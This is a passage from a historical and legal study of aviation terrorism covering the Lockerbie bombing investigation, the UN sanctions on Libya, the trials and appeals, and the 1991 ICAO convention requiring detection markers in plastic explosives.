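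The legal objection is weaker than it seemed at Rome. Irwin's committee believed that the United States could lawfully suspend services to a state that failed to act against hijackers in "blackmail" cases, whether or not the two had an air agreement. International law generally lets a state withhold what it owes to another that has wronged it, although lawyers dispute whether countries not directly harmed may do the same. That argument works best against a party to the Hague Convention, such as Afghanistan, because it is hard to say which obligation a sanction enforces against a state that never joined. Britain avoided the problem by reading the declaration narrowly. In December 1981 a minister described it as a response to breaches of Article 7, which requires a state to extradite a hijacker or submit the case for prosecution (Hansard, 1981). On that reading, a country whose prosecutors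 honestly decided not to charge a hijacker should not face a flight ban, though the declaration's wording might allow one.

Selectivity is a more serious problem. Western governments had given refuge or short sentences to hijackers fleeing communist countries, and no one proposed stopping flights to West Germany. The South African case shows that the declaration could also be used against a government the United States wanted to keep as a partner. But the seven governments both made the accusations and judged them, without the kind of independent fact-finding the Nordic countries had proposed. Algeria politely declined to join, replying that the UN should deal with terrorism and that the declaration might affect national liberation movements.

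Flight bans also affect people who had no part in sheltering a hijacker, including migrant workers, students and families. Irwin also worried that lost trade and tourism would further weaken the governments of Lebanon and Jordan, which were struggling to control armed groups on their own territory. The declaration partly meets this concern, because it applies to a country that "refuses" to prosecute, and a government that cannot catch the hijackers has not refused. Travellers, including officials of the sheltering state, could usually change aircraft in a third country, though this took extra time and money. This limited both the harm to passengers and the pressure on the government.

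## The Lockerbie investigation, UN sanctions on Libya and the trials

Opponents of flight bans argued in Rome in 1973 that only the UN Security Council could order collective sanctions. In March 1992 the Council ordered a flight ban against Libya, which had refused to hand over two men whom Britain and the United States accused of bombing Pan Am flight 103.

### From wreckage to suspects

The aircraft, a Boeing 747 bound for New York, left London Heathrow on the evening of 21 December 1988. A bomb in the forward hold exploded 38 minutes after take-off, 31,000 feet above the Scottish town of Lockerbie, according to ABC News' *US judge eyes January trial date for Libyan man* (2026). It killed all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. In COPFS's *Lockerbie appeal statement from the Lord Advocate*, Scotland's chief prosecutor called the bombing the deadliest terrorist attack on UK soil.

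*Opinion of the Court*, the 2001 judgment of Scotland's High Court of Justiciary, describes how investigators traced the bomb. Engineers who rebuilt part of the fuselage found a shattered patch about 20 inches square, with the surrounding metal bent outwards. A luggage container that had stood beside this patch had soot and pitting. A chemist found traces of PETN and RDX, ingredients of plastic explosives such as Semtex. Calculations from the damage suggested a charge of only about 450 grams. The bombing helped bring about the 1991 convention on marking plastic explosives.

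To distinguish the clothes packed around the bomb from those in neighbouring suitcases, the scientists then examined what the blast had driven into the cloth. A garment that held pieces of a radio or of a suitcase's inner divider, but none of the suitcase's outer shell, had very probably been in the suitcase with the bomb. Twelve items of clothing and an umbrella met this test. The suitcase was a brown Samsonite, and scraps of an owner's manual identified the radio as a Toshiba RT-SF 16.

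The radio suggested a link to the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine – General Command (PFLP-GC), a breakaway from the group behind the 1970 hijackings. Two months before the bombing, West German police had arrested members of a PFLP-GC cell and recovered a Toshiba radio converted into a bomb. Iran had a possible motive for hiring such a group, because an American warship had shot down an Iranian airliner that July, killing 290 people. The cell also built bombs with a pressure switch that started a short timer once an aircraft had climbed, and one loaded at Heathrow could well have exploded 38 minutes into the flight.

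But the German radio was a different model. The cell's bomb-maker, Marwan Khreesat, was a Jordanian intelligence agent who had orders not to prime his bombs. He told the FBI that he never used radios with two speakers, like the RT-SF 16. Investigators also looked at Mohamed Abo Talb, an Egyptian living in Sweden who had visited Malta in October 1988 and later received a life sentence for other bombings. The judges accepted that there was "a great deal of suspicion" about him and his circle, but found no evidence that they had the means or the intention to destroy an airliner.

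Labels on the clothes led police to Mary's House, a shop in Sliema, Malta, on 1 September 1989. One of its owners, Tony Gauci, remembered a Libyan who had bought a tweed jacket, a Babygro, pyjamas, shirts and an umbrella shortly before Christmas, apparently without caring what he bought.

The other link to Libya was a fragment of green circuit board, embedded in a charred piece of shirt that searchers had found in January 1989. In June 1990 an FBI officer showed investigators an MST-13 timer, and part of its circuit board matched the fragment almost exactly. The manufacturer, the Swiss company MEBO, had supplied a substantial number of these timers to Libya.

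### The charges and the bombing of UTA 772

In November 1991 Scottish and American prosecutors charged two Libyans. They alleged that Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, a former head of security at Libyan Arab Airlines, was an intelligence officer. Al Amin Khalifa Fhimah had been the airline's station manager at Luqa airport in Malta.

France was investigating a separate bombing. On 19 September 1989 a bomb had destroyed UTA flight 772, a French DC-10 flying from Brazzaville to Paris via N'Djamena, over the desert in Niger, killing all 170 people on board. The investigating judge, Jean-Louis Bruguière, issued arrest warrants for four Libyan officials in October 1991, including Abdullah al-Senussi, Muammar Gaddafi's brother-in-law. A Paris court tried six Libyans in their absence and sentenced them to life imprisonment in March 1999.

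On 27 November 1991 Britain and the United States demanded that Libya surrender the Lockerbie suspects, disclose everything it knew, accept responsibility for its officials' actions and pay compensation. France demanded cooperation with its own inquiry.

### Libya's case under the Montreal Convention

Libya, Britain and the United States were parties to the Montreal Convention, and Libya said it was already complying with the convention's duty to prosecute or extradite suspects. It had no extradition treaty with either of the others, and its law prohibited extraditing its own citizens. It had therefore opened a criminal inquiry under a Libyan judge, and it asked the other two governments for their evidence, citing the convention's requirement that parties assist each other in criminal proceedings.

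Libya had a strong argument on the wording of the Montreal Convention, which does not give the country that suffered an attack a better claim to try the suspects. Britain and the United States replied that Libya could not credibly investigate a crime that its own government had allegedly ordered. Their argument was also strong, because few people believed that Libyan prosecutors would treat a case against Libyan intelligence like any other serious crime, as the treaty required. The convention provided for governments that sympathised with a bomber, but apart from its disputes clause it had no procedure for a government accused of ordering an attack.

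Libya invoked the disputes clause of the Montreal Convention. It proposed arbitration in January 1992, and on 3 March it took the United States and the United Kingdom to the International Court of Justice. The two countries had already gone to the Security Council.

### The Security Council's three resolutions

| Resolution | Vote | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 731 (21 January 1992) | Unanimous | Urged Libya to respond fully to the British, American and French requests. It contained no sanctions. |
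| 748 (31 March 1992) | 10 to 0, with 5 abstentions | From 15 April, states had to refuse take-off, landing and overflight to any aircraft flying to or from Libya, except for humanitarian flights that a UN committee approved. They also had to stop supplying arms, aircraft, aircraft parts and maintenance, shut down Libyan Arab Airlines' offices and reduce the number of Libyan diplomats. |
| 883 (11 November 1993) | 11 to 0, with 4 abstentions | From 1 December, states had to freeze the Libyan government's funds abroad, stop supplying listed equipment for refineries and oil terminals, and end most remaining dealings with Libyan aviation. |

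The flight ban in Resolution 748 was much broader than the one in the Bonn Declaration. It bound every UN member, so a Libyan could no longer fly from Tripoli to Istanbul and change there for Frankfurt. Travellers instead went by road to Tunisia or by ferry to Malta and flew from there.

Resolution 883 did not ban purchases of Libyan oil, the measure that would have hurt Libya most. Several European countries depended on Libyan crude, and the asset freeze exempted income from new sales of oil, gas and farm products. The resolution allowed the sanctions to be suspended if the two suspects appeared before a British or American court and Libya satisfied the French judges about UTA 772.

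### The International Court of Justice

Libya asked the court for an interim order to stop Britain and the United States from coercing it into surrendering the men. The hearings ended on 28 March 1992, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 748 three days later. On 14 April the court refused the order by 11 votes to 5. It reasoned that Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, and that under Article 103 Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. The resolution therefore appeared to override, for the time being, any right the Montreal Convention gave Libya to try its own citizens.

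Several judges were uneasy that, while the court was deliberating, two of the parties had helped to pass the resolution that decided the outcome.

In February 1998 the court rejected Britain's and America's objections to hearing the case, by 13 votes to 3 in the British case and 13 to 2 in the American one. They had argued that the resolutions replaced any dispute under the treaty. The court held that its jurisdiction depended on the position when Libya filed its case, and at that time only Resolution 731, a recommendation, existed. It left the question of whether the later resolutions defeated Libya's claim for the main hearing. The parties withdrew the case in September 2003, before the court had decided that question or whether the Council may take away a right that an aviation treaty gives to a state.

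### A Scottish court in the Netherlands

Robert Black, a professor of Scots law at Edinburgh, went to Libya to look for a compromise. In January 1994 he proposed a trial under Scots law in a neutral country, with a panel of judges instead of a jury. Libya and the suspects' lawyers soon accepted the idea, but Britain and the United States rejected it for more than four years.

Britain and the United States changed their minds about holding a trial in a neutral country as support for the sanctions weakened. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity resolved that its members would stop observing the flight ban that September unless the two governments agreed to such a trial. The International Court of Justice's ruling in February had also made it harder to dismiss Libya's legal case. On 24 August the two governments offered a trial in the Netherlands, and three days later the Security Council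 endorsed the offer in Resolution 1192.

Libya still wanted assurances, so UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan wrote to Gaddafi in February 1999 that the prosecutors would not use the two men to undermine the Libyan regime. Megrahi and Fhimah arrived in the Netherlands on 5 April, and the UN suspended its sanctions the same day.

The trial began on 3 May 2000 at Camp Zeist, a former American air base near Utrecht (Black, 2000, *From Lockerbie to Zeist*). Apart from the location and the lack of a jury, it was an ordinary Scottish murder trial, and anyone convicted would serve the sentence in Scotland. Libya avoided handing over its citizens on British or American soil, and Britain kept control of the prosecution.

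### How the judges reached their verdict

No witness saw anyone load the suitcase. The prosecution argued that it travelled unaccompanied on an Air Malta flight from Luqa to Frankfurt, then on a feeder flight to Heathrow, where airline staff loaded it onto flight 103. Records from Frankfurt suggested that a bag from the Malta flight had gone onto the feeder flight, although no passenger had made that connection. The judges could not explain how anyone had got the suitcase past security at Luqa, which they called "a major difficulty" for the prosecution. They still found that the clothes, the Libyan customer, the timer and the Frankfurt records together pointed to Malta and to a Libyan plot.

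The evidence against Megrahi was circumstantial. The judges decided that the clothes were bought on 7 December 1988, when Megrahi was staying in a hotel near Gauci's shop, and Gauci said Megrahi resembled the customer. Megrahi also had business links with MEBO. On 20 December he flew to Malta on a passport that the Libyan authorities had issued to him in the name of Abdusamad, and he left the next morning at about the time someone must have planted the bomb. He had denied both that trip and his links with MEBO in an interview with the journalist Pierre Salinger, but the judges did not believe him.

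The main evidence against Fhimah was his diary. One entry read "Take taggs from Air Malta", and prosecutors argued that he had obtained the baggage tags that sent the suitcase to New York. The judges thought the entry might well be sinister, but there was no evidence that he was at the airport on 21 December or knew of a plan to destroy an aircraft. They also rejected the testimony of Abdul Majid, a former airline colleague and CIA informant, who said he had seen the two men arrive in Malta with a brown suitcase. Scots law requires evidence from more than one source, so they acquitted Fhimah.

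The trial transcript, *Day 86* (2001), records that Lord Sutherland announced a guilty verdict against Megrahi on 31 January 2001. Megrahi's life sentence later carried a minimum term of 27 years, according to the SCCRC's *Statement of Reasons* (2012).

### Doubts about the conviction

Gauci's evidence was the weakest part of the case. In court he said of Megrahi, "He resembles him a lot", according to Scottish Legal News' *High Court rejects final posthumous appeal against Lockerbie bomber's conviction*. But he had first described a man of about 50 who was at least six feet tall, and Megrahi was 36 and about five feet eight. The purchase date of 7 December was also doubtful. Gauci remembered that the customer bought the umbrella because it was raining, but a meteorologist testified that there was probably no rain in Sliema that evening. Light rain had fallen on 23 November, when no evidence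 placed Megrahi in Malta.

Another criticism is that the bomb may have been loaded at Heathrow. A baggage loader, John Bedford, had told police that he saw a brown hard-shell case, of the Samsonite type, in the luggage container before the feeder flight from Frankfurt landed. If that case held the bomb, the bomb had not come through Malta. The judges thought that staff might have moved the case Bedford saw to another corner of the container when they added the Frankfurt luggage. They could not exclude the possibility that the bomb was loaded at Heathrow, but considered the Malta evidence stronger.

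Megrahi's first appeal included new evidence of a broken padlock at Heathrow on the night before the bombing. Five judges heard the appeal at Camp Zeist in early 2002 and refused it on 14 March, as the High Court of Justiciary's *Opinion of the Court* (2002) records.

The Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission (SCCRC), an independent body that can send questionable convictions back to the appeal court, then spent three years and £1.1 million reviewing the case and interviewed 45 witnesses, according to *Review rejects key Lockerbie 'evidence'* (Dixon, 2007). In June 2007 it concluded that Megrahi might have suffered a miscarriage of justice. It saw no reasonable basis for the finding that the sale took place on 7 December, as new evidence about when Sliema's Christmas lights went on suggested an earlier date. It also found that Gauci had seen a magazine photograph linking Megrahi to the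 bombing four days before he picked him out at an identity parade. However, it rejected allegations that investigators had fabricated evidence.

Megrahi had terminal cancer and dropped this second appeal in August 2009, days before the Scottish government released him on compassionate grounds. He died in Tripoli in 2012. Some relatives of the victims tried to continue the case, but judges ruled that only people close to the convicted man could bring such appeals under the law, as the Law Society of Scotland's *Appeal court explains why Lockerbie relatives cannot seek conviction review* reports.

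The SCCRC referred the case again in 2020, this time for Megrahi's family. His son also asked to add grounds based on undisclosed CIA cables, according to Scottish Legal News' *Son of Lockerbie bomber succeeds in obtaining order allowing appeal*. The family's lawyers wanted two secret documents that, they argued, referred to the possibility that other groups had the same type of timer. Scottish Legal News' *Lockerbie appeal* reports that the court refused to release them. On 15 January 2021 five judges refused the appeal, according to the Judiciary of Scotland's *Megrahi decision summary* (2021). The family then failed to get permission to appeal to the UK Supreme Court, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Megrahi applicant refused permission for UKSC appeal* (2021).

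The commission and the appeal court disagreed less directly than these results suggest. The commission had to decide whether there might have been a miscarriage of justice, while the court had to decide whether any reasonable jury could have convicted, and would interfere only in exceptional circumstances. A doubtful verdict can pass the court's test. Without the date of 7 December, very little connects Megrahi to the clothes, and the case against him depends mostly on his trip under a false name and his links with MEBO. The evidence for a Libyan role is stronger because it does not depend on Gauci recognising one man, although it does depend on the timer. Some of Megrahi's supporters dispute the timer evidence too, citing tests in which the metal coating on the fragment differed from that on the boards MEBO used. *I thought the Lockerbie bombing was a closed case* (Bonnar, 2026) reports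 that Jim Swire, whose daughter died on the flight, believes Iran was responsible.

### Compensation and the end of sanctions

The sanctions stayed suspended for more than four years before the Security Council lifted them. Britain and the United States still wanted compensation and an acceptance of responsibility. On 15 August 2003 Libya wrote to the Council that it "accepts responsibility for the actions of its officials". It had agreed to pay up to $10 million for each Lockerbie victim, or $2.7 billion in all. The families would receive 40 per cent when the UN sanctions ended, 40 per cent when the United States lifted its trade sanctions, and the rest when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

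France delayed the vote because the UTA families had received far less, a total of roughly $33 million after the Paris trial. The Council lifted the sanctions on 12 September 2003 by 13 votes to none, with France and the United States abstaining. In January 2004 a foundation run by Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam agreed to pay the UTA families another $170 million, or $1 million for each victim. The Lockerbie families received their final instalment only in 2008, under a wider settlement between Libya and the United States.

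The letter is poor evidence of who planted the bomb. Libya's prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, said in 2004 that his country had paid to "buy peace", and Saif al-Islam later said it had accepted responsibility only to end the sanctions.

Libya's reasons for surrendering the suspects are also disputed. One explanation is that the sanctions made it harder to maintain the oil industry and obtain foreign investment, and that oil prices had also collapsed by 1998. But Libya had accepted a trial in a neutral country in 1994, when the asset freeze was only weeks old, so the sanctions cannot have been the only reason. The political scientist Ian Hurd instead emphasised Libya's diplomacy. In his account, Libya persuaded other governments that the sanctions were unfair by presenting itself as the side that respected international law, until Britain and the United States had to compromise or see the sanctions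 collapse. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argued that Libya gave in once Washington limited its demands and stopped seeking to overthrow Gaddafi, a view consistent with Annan's letter.

Gaddafi handed over the suspects in 1999, and his representatives offered the $2.7 billion in 2002. Both steps came before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which some American officials credited with Libya's change of policy. The invasion cannot explain the handover, but it may help to explain why Gaddafi gave up his chemical and nuclear weapons programmes in December 2003.

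The most likely account combines these explanations. Sanctions gave Libya a reason to settle, but it surrendered the suspects only after Britain and the United States dropped their demand for a trial in one of their own countries. This result would have discouraged the seven governments that had threatened flight bans at Bonn, because even a ban binding on every UN member, together with an arms embargo and an asset freeze, took seven years to bring two suspects before a court.

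### The American case against Al-Marimi

In December 2020 American prosecutors charged a third Libyan, Abu Agila Mohammad Mas'ud Kheir Al-Marimi, with making the bomb. They relied partly on a confession he allegedly made in a Libyan prison in 2012. One of Libya's rival governments handed him over to the United States in 2022, although the two countries still had no extradition treaty. He pleaded not guilty in February 2023, and his lawyers say he confessed under duress.

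Al-Marimi faces two counts of destroying an aircraft resulting in death, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Prosecutors allege that he and others acted on Gaddafi's orders, ABC News reports. In the FBI's account of the confession, both Megrahi and Fhimah took part in the plot, although the Scottish judges acquitted Fhimah.

The trial was due to start in Washington on 26 August 2026. A week earlier, the judge, Dabney Friedrich, warned prosecutors about authenticating their evidence, according to *Judge in Lockerbie trial tells prosecutors 'proceed at your own peril'* (Combs, 2026). *Lockerbie families face another agonizing wait as final suspect's trial is delayed* (Arab News, 2026) reports that she postponed the trial on 24 August after new evidence emerged that neither side had known about. Neither the court nor the lawyers have said publicly what the evidence is, but the defence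 told the judge it would need to question new witnesses and call more experts.

On 5 October Friedrich confirmed 19 January 2027 as the start date for jury selection. The trial should last about two months.

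## The 1991 convention on marking plastic explosives

The Lockerbie bomb contained only about 450 grams of plastic explosive. The aviation treaties of the time required governments to deal with bombers but set no rules for the explosive itself. In March 1991, a little over two years after the bombing, states agreed that manufacturers must add a chemical to plastic explosive to make it easier to detect. ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991) contains the text with later amendments.

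Plastic explosive is useful to bombers, soldiers and engineers alike because it is waterproof, stable, easy to mould by hand and safe to handle, since it explodes only with a detonator. *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee* (Piera Valdés, 2025), a review for ICAO, lists lawful uses in mining, construction, landscaping and the armed forces. These uses meant that a ban was not feasible, so the treaty lets states make and use as much plastic explosive as they like, provided it contains a marker.

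### Why vapour detectors missed plastic explosive

A vapour detector draws in air from around a bag and tests it for molecules of explosive, so it works only if the explosive evaporates. Vapour pressure is the usual measure of how readily a substance evaporates. It is the pressure the vapour reaches in a closed container once molecules are returning to the solid or liquid as fast as they are leaving it.

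C-4, an American military plastic explosive, is 91 per cent RDX, a high explosive that hardly evaporates. *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), a study by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, concluded that commercial vapour detectors had essentially no chance of finding RDX vapour from hidden C-4.

The treaty uses vapour pressure to define the explosives it covers. They must contain at least one high explosive that, when pure, has a vapour pressure below 10⁻⁴ pascals (Pa) at 25°C. They must also contain a binder, and the mixture must be mouldable or flexible at room temperature. Normal air pressure is 101,325 Pa, so dividing a vapour pressure by that figure gives the largest share of the surrounding air that the vapour can make up:

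- **The treaty's limit:** 10⁻⁴ ÷ 101,325 is about 1 × 10⁻⁹, or one part per billion.
- **RDX:** the National Research Council gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ torr, an older unit equal to about 133 Pa. That is 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ Pa, or about 1.8 parts per trillion, some 500 times below the limit.
- **DMNB, the most widely favoured marker:** 2.07 × 10⁻³ torr is 0.28 Pa, or about 2.7 parts per million, some 2,800 times above the limit.

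Saturated air holds about 1.5 million times as much DMNB as RDX. The National Research Council describes marked C-4 as about a million times easier to detect than unmarked C-4. Air around a packed suitcase never reaches saturation, but a detector needs only picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DMNB. Under the current rules, a charge the size of the Lockerbie bomb would contain at least 4.5 grams.

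TNT's vapour pressure, equivalent to about four parts per billion in air, is just above the treaty's limit, so a mouldable explosive with TNT as its only high explosive would not need a marker.

### The permitted markers

The idea came in the late 1970s, when scientists noticed that many commercial and military explosives were easy to detect because they had accidentally picked up traces of ethylene glycol dinitrate (EGDN), a volatile explosive, during manufacture or storage. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had been funding research on markers since 1965. Its most promising candidates evaporated so fast that they had to be sealed in microscopic capsules, and Congress stopped the work in 1980.

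After Lockerbie, ICAO's specialists looked for chemicals that existing detectors could recognise and that evaporated so slowly that they didn't need capsules. They assessed 20 to 30 compounds for detectability, lifetime, safety, toxicity, effect on the explosive, environmental harm and cost, and chose four. The treaty now permits three of them.

| Marker | Minimum share of the finished explosive, by mass | Saturated vapour in air at 25°C | Change since 1991 |
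|---|---|---|---|
| DMNB (2,3-dimethyl-2,3-dinitrobutane) | 1.0% | 2.7 parts per million | Minimum raised from 0.1% on 19 December 2005 |
| EGDN (ethylene glycol dinitrate) | 0.2% | 37 parts per million | None |
| p-MNT (para-mononitrotoluene) | 0.5% | 54 parts per million | None |
| o-MNT (ortho-mononitrotoluene) | Formerly 0.5% | 191 parts per million | Deleted on 27 March 2002 |

The most volatile marker disappears soonest, so it is not the best one. Both forms of MNT have a distinct smell and gave explosives workers severe headaches, and by 1995 the specialists had recommended deleting o-MNT. EGDN is a sensitive liquid explosive. The Czech makers of Semtex used it after 1991 but gave it up in 1995, because even with better ventilation they could not get the EGDN in the factory air below the legal limit for workers.

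DMNB has no known industrial use, so false alarms are unlikely. Adding 1 per cent DMNB to C-4 did not change the explosive's stability, sensitivity or detonation speed, and researchers predicted that the DMNB would last more than 20 years in a standard block. In one set of tests, a cheap portable detector found small amounts of C-4 inside a packed suitcase, even when the explosive was marked at the original minimum of 0.1 per cent. A higher concentration keeps an explosive detectable for longer, and American manufacturers were already using 1 per cent years before the treaty required it.

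Developing the capability to mark C-4 cost the United States about $6.1 million. The marker then added $0.40 a pound to an explosive that cost $11 to $20, an increase of 2 to 4 per cent. The National Research Council's figure of 1 to 2 per cent fits the $0.20 a pound that the marker was soon expected to cost.

### From Lockerbie to the Montreal conference

ICAO's Committee on Unlawful Interference met on 9 January 1989, less than three weeks after the bombing. On 30 January the ICAO Council asked its president to set up a group of explosives specialists. It then passed a resolution urging states to speed up research on detection and to consider an international system for marking explosives. Piera Valdés dates the resolution to 31 January, but Tswanya dates it to 16 February. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection*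 (2010), a summary of the treaty's history, also places it in February. The specialists met in March and concluded that marking was technically possible.

On 14 June 1989 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 635. It expressed concern at how easily terrorists could use plastic explosives "with little risk of detection" and urged ICAO to intensify its work on a marking system. It also urged all states, especially those that produce plastic explosives, to research ways of making them easier to detect. Unlike the later resolutions on Libya, it imposed no obligations, but it gave ICAO a mandate. Two weeks later the ICAO Council made the treaty the Legal Committee's top priority.

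At the ICAO Assembly that autumn, Britain and Czechoslovakia proposed the resolution that started the drafting. Britain had suffered the attack, and Czechoslovakia made Semtex, the explosive investigators blamed for it. Their partnership must have made it hard for other producers to argue that marking was impractical or directed against their industry. A British minister later told Parliament that the treaty resulted from this joint initiative (Hansard, 1991).

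In 1990 ICAO convened a legal subcommittee, a full session of the Legal Committee, a joint session of lawyers and explosives specialists, and another meeting of the specialists. Piera Valdés calls this schedule unprecedented and attributes it to the political pressure of the time. The diplomatic conference opened in Montreal on 12 February 1991 with a speech by UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar. It is the only ICAO treaty conference that a secretary-general has attended. Delegates adopted the text by consensus on 1 March, and 41 states signed it that day.

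States signed the 1971 Montreal Convention nineteen months after the Swissair bombing, so Piera Valdés cannot be right that ICAO has never completed another treaty as quickly as the 1991 convention. The speed is still remarkable for a treaty that regulates an industrial product and covers military stocks.

Some delegates thought the treaty was long overdue. Cuba's representative recalled the 1976 bombing of the Cubana airliner, which he attributed to C-4, and complained that ICAO had only condemned it at the time. India's representative said that the inquiry into the 1985 Air India bombing had called for a review of aviation security, but that no tangible international action had followed until after the Lockerbie bombing.

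### What the negotiators left out

As the subcommittee's rapporteur, the British lawyer A. W. G. Kean prepared the first draft, which looked much like the Hague and Montreal Conventions. He wanted to create new international crimes, with rules on custody, prosecution and extradition. Tswanya, who attended the 1991 conference as an observer, used the drafts and minutes to trace how these and other proposals disappeared.

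Britain submitted a rival text that left out criminal penalties and dealt only with manufacture, movement, an expert commission and technical annexes. Its supporters considered it less confrontational, and it became the basis of the treaty. Germany had also proposed criminal clauses, and Argentina was still asking for them at the conference. Other delegates argued that possessing unmarked explosive was not serious enough to be an international crime, and that existing treaties already covered bombing an aircraft. The second argument holds for bombers, but not for a manufacturer who secretly sells unmarked explosive and then flees abroad, because this treaty does not oblige any state to prosecute or extradite him.

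The British text was stricter than Kean's in that it covered explosives held by the military and police, which he would have exempted.

The United States proposed clauses on consultation and reporting. Another delegation asked for inspections and for central reporting of all manufacture, sales and transfers. Tswanya thought these proposals even more contentious than criminal penalties, because they would have brought the treaty close to disarmament law, under which states accept checks on their weapons. Of these proposals, only a duty to keep the ICAO Council informed of measures taken survived, and ICAO does not verify what states report. This omission has probably mattered more than any other, because nobody can say with confidence how much unmarked explosive remains.

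**Other explosives.** The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, wanted the treaty to cover all industrially made explosives, civilian and military. Ten states, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France, spoke against a wider scope. They pointed out that the UN and ICAO had asked only for rules on plastic explosives, and that the specialists had tested markers only on those. They argued that expanding the treaty could undo the progress already made, and that a later protocol could add other materials. Piera Valdés quotes John Augustin, a commentator on the treaty, as concluding that negotiators had put quick entry into force ahead of possible long-term effectiveness.

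Cost was another reason to limit the treaty to plastic explosives. Commercial explosives based on ammonium nitrate sold for about $0.10 a pound in the 1990s. According to the National Research Council, adding even 0.1 per cent DMNB would have raised their price by about a fifth. Quarries and mines use so much of these explosives that the marker might also have spread through the environment and set off false alarms.

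Brazil repeatedly proposed that marking should also identify an explosive's manufacturer. Michael Milde, then the director of ICAO's legal bureau, agreed that this would make leaks easier to trace and said that leaving it out may have been a missed opportunity. DMNB cannot identify the manufacturer because it is the same chemical in every factory. Investigators would need an identification taggant, which American manufacturers of other explosives had long resisted.

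Poorer countries lost two further arguments. Many of their delegates wanted each state to destroy its old explosives on its own territory, because they feared that richer countries would dump the material or its toxic residue on them. No industrialised state supported them, and for most stocks they got only a statement by the chairman that parties would avoid dumping. They also wanted the treaty to require wealthy states to provide technical help, but got only an appeal for it in a separate resolution.

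### What the treaty requires

A state party must prohibit and prevent the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives on its territory. It must also stop them from entering or leaving, except when its military or police authorities move old stocks for purposes consistent with the treaty, such as an army exercise in an allied country.

For stocks that existed when the treaty took effect in a country, the deadline depends on who holds them. Russia became a party on 18 November 2007, so its dates show how the rules work:

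- Quarries, laboratories and other civilian holders had three years, until November 2010, to use up their unmarked explosive, mark it, destroy it or make it permanently ineffective.
- The military and police had fifteen years, until November 2022, to do the same with loose stocks, meaning explosive that was not already part of a weapon.
- Unmarked explosive built into military devices has no deadline. This covers devices that existed in November 2007 and those that Russia made in the following three years. Later ones must contain marked explosive.

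American delegates defended the shorter deadline for civilian stocks by arguing that thieves and smugglers could more easily obtain explosives from private stores. Armed forces had larger stocks, and destroying them quickly would have been expensive, harmful to the environment and, in some governments' view, a risk to national defence.

The exemption for military devices is broad. The treaty's list includes shells, bombs, mines, missiles, rockets, shaped charges and grenades, but it is not exhaustive. Each state decides under its own law what counts as a device made exclusively for military or police purposes. A country can therefore comply fully while keeping weapons that contain unmarked explosive for as long as those weapons last.

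States may also keep limited amounts of unmarked explosive for research, forensic work, and training people to use detection equipment. If they discover any other unmarked explosive, such as a terrorist group's cache, they must destroy it as soon as possible.

The treaty does not require airports to buy detectors. A marker can reveal a bomb only if someone checks the bag with a suitable machine or a trained dog, and the treaty leaves that screening to other rules.

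### Entry into force and the five-producer condition

A marking treaty would achieve little if only countries without explosives factories joined it. The drafters therefore required 35 states to join before the convention could enter into force, including at least five producers of plastic explosives. Each state declares whether it is a producer when it joins. Tswanya points out that states assess themselves because there were no reliable statistics on who made or used such explosives.

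The dates in ICAO's list of parties show that the treaty took longer to reach 35 members than to meet its condition on producers. By April 1995, Norway, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Spain and Switzerland had joined as producers. The British government told Parliament in March 1991 that it hoped to ratify "at an early date", but it did so only in April 1997, the same month as the United States. Ghana became the 35th member on 22 April 1998, and the treaty entered into force sixty days later, on 21 June. Eleven of the first 35 members were producers.

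Ratification took more than seven years, over three times as long as the negotiations and longer than for the Tokyo Convention. The delay postponed every deadline for clearing old stocks, because those deadlines begin only when the treaty binds a state. Horacek, Mostak and Stancl (2001), in *Detection of Plastic Explosives*, report full-scale production of marked explosives, including Semtex, from 1991, years before the treaty took effect.

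### How the technical rules change

A technical annex defines plastic explosives and lists the markers, and states can amend it without negotiating another treaty. A commission of 15 to 19 explosives experts, appointed by the ICAO Council, recommends changes. If the Council agrees with a recommendation, it notifies the parties, who have 90 days to comment. After the commission considers the comments, the Council may formally propose the amendment. The amendment is adopted unless at least five parties object in writing within another 90 days, and it normally takes effect 180 days later.

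A state that objects to an amendment is not bound by it unless the state later accepts it. If five or more states object, the amendment returns to the commission, and the Council may call a conference of all parties.

The figure of five was a compromise. Some delegations refused to let a single state block an amendment, while others refused to be bound by a rule they had voted against. An American delegate pointed out that some treaties outside civil aviation allow certain obligations to change without each party's express consent. Tswanya gives the example of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, under which a qualified majority can adopt some changes that bind every party. Many governments would not accept such a rule. Under the version they chose, silence counts as consent, so a change does not have to wait for dozens of parliaments to act.

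Both changes to the markers went through this procedure. Parties adopted the deletion of o-MNT on 27 September 2001, and it took effect six months later. The specialists had recommended the deletion by 1995, but the quick procedure could not begin until the treaty was in force and the commission existed. The commission first met in December 1999.

The procedure applies only to the annex. Japan proposed a clause that would have let two-thirds of the parties, including at least five producers, bring amendments to the rest of the treaty into force. Germany and the United States strongly opposed it. Others thought general treaty law was sufficient, and the conference left the clause out. Adding explosives that are not plastic would therefore require states to negotiate and ratify a new agreement.

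### Membership and compliance

The treaty had 156 parties in September 2025, according to Piera Valdés. ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* records that Iran joined on 30 June 2026, which makes 157. Twenty-five of the parties on ICAO's earlier list have declared themselves producers, including the United States, Russia, India, France, Britain and Germany.

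China is the most important country that has not joined the treaty. It took part in the negotiations, and the treaty applies in Hong Kong, which Britain included in its ratification two months before the 1997 handover. Israel and Pakistan signed in 1991 but have not ratified, nor have Belize, Guinea-Bissau and Mauritius. Indonesia and Venezuela, which also spoke at the conference, are not parties either. The treaty does not require any of these countries to mark the plastic explosives they make, but parties to the treaty may not import unmarked explosives from them.

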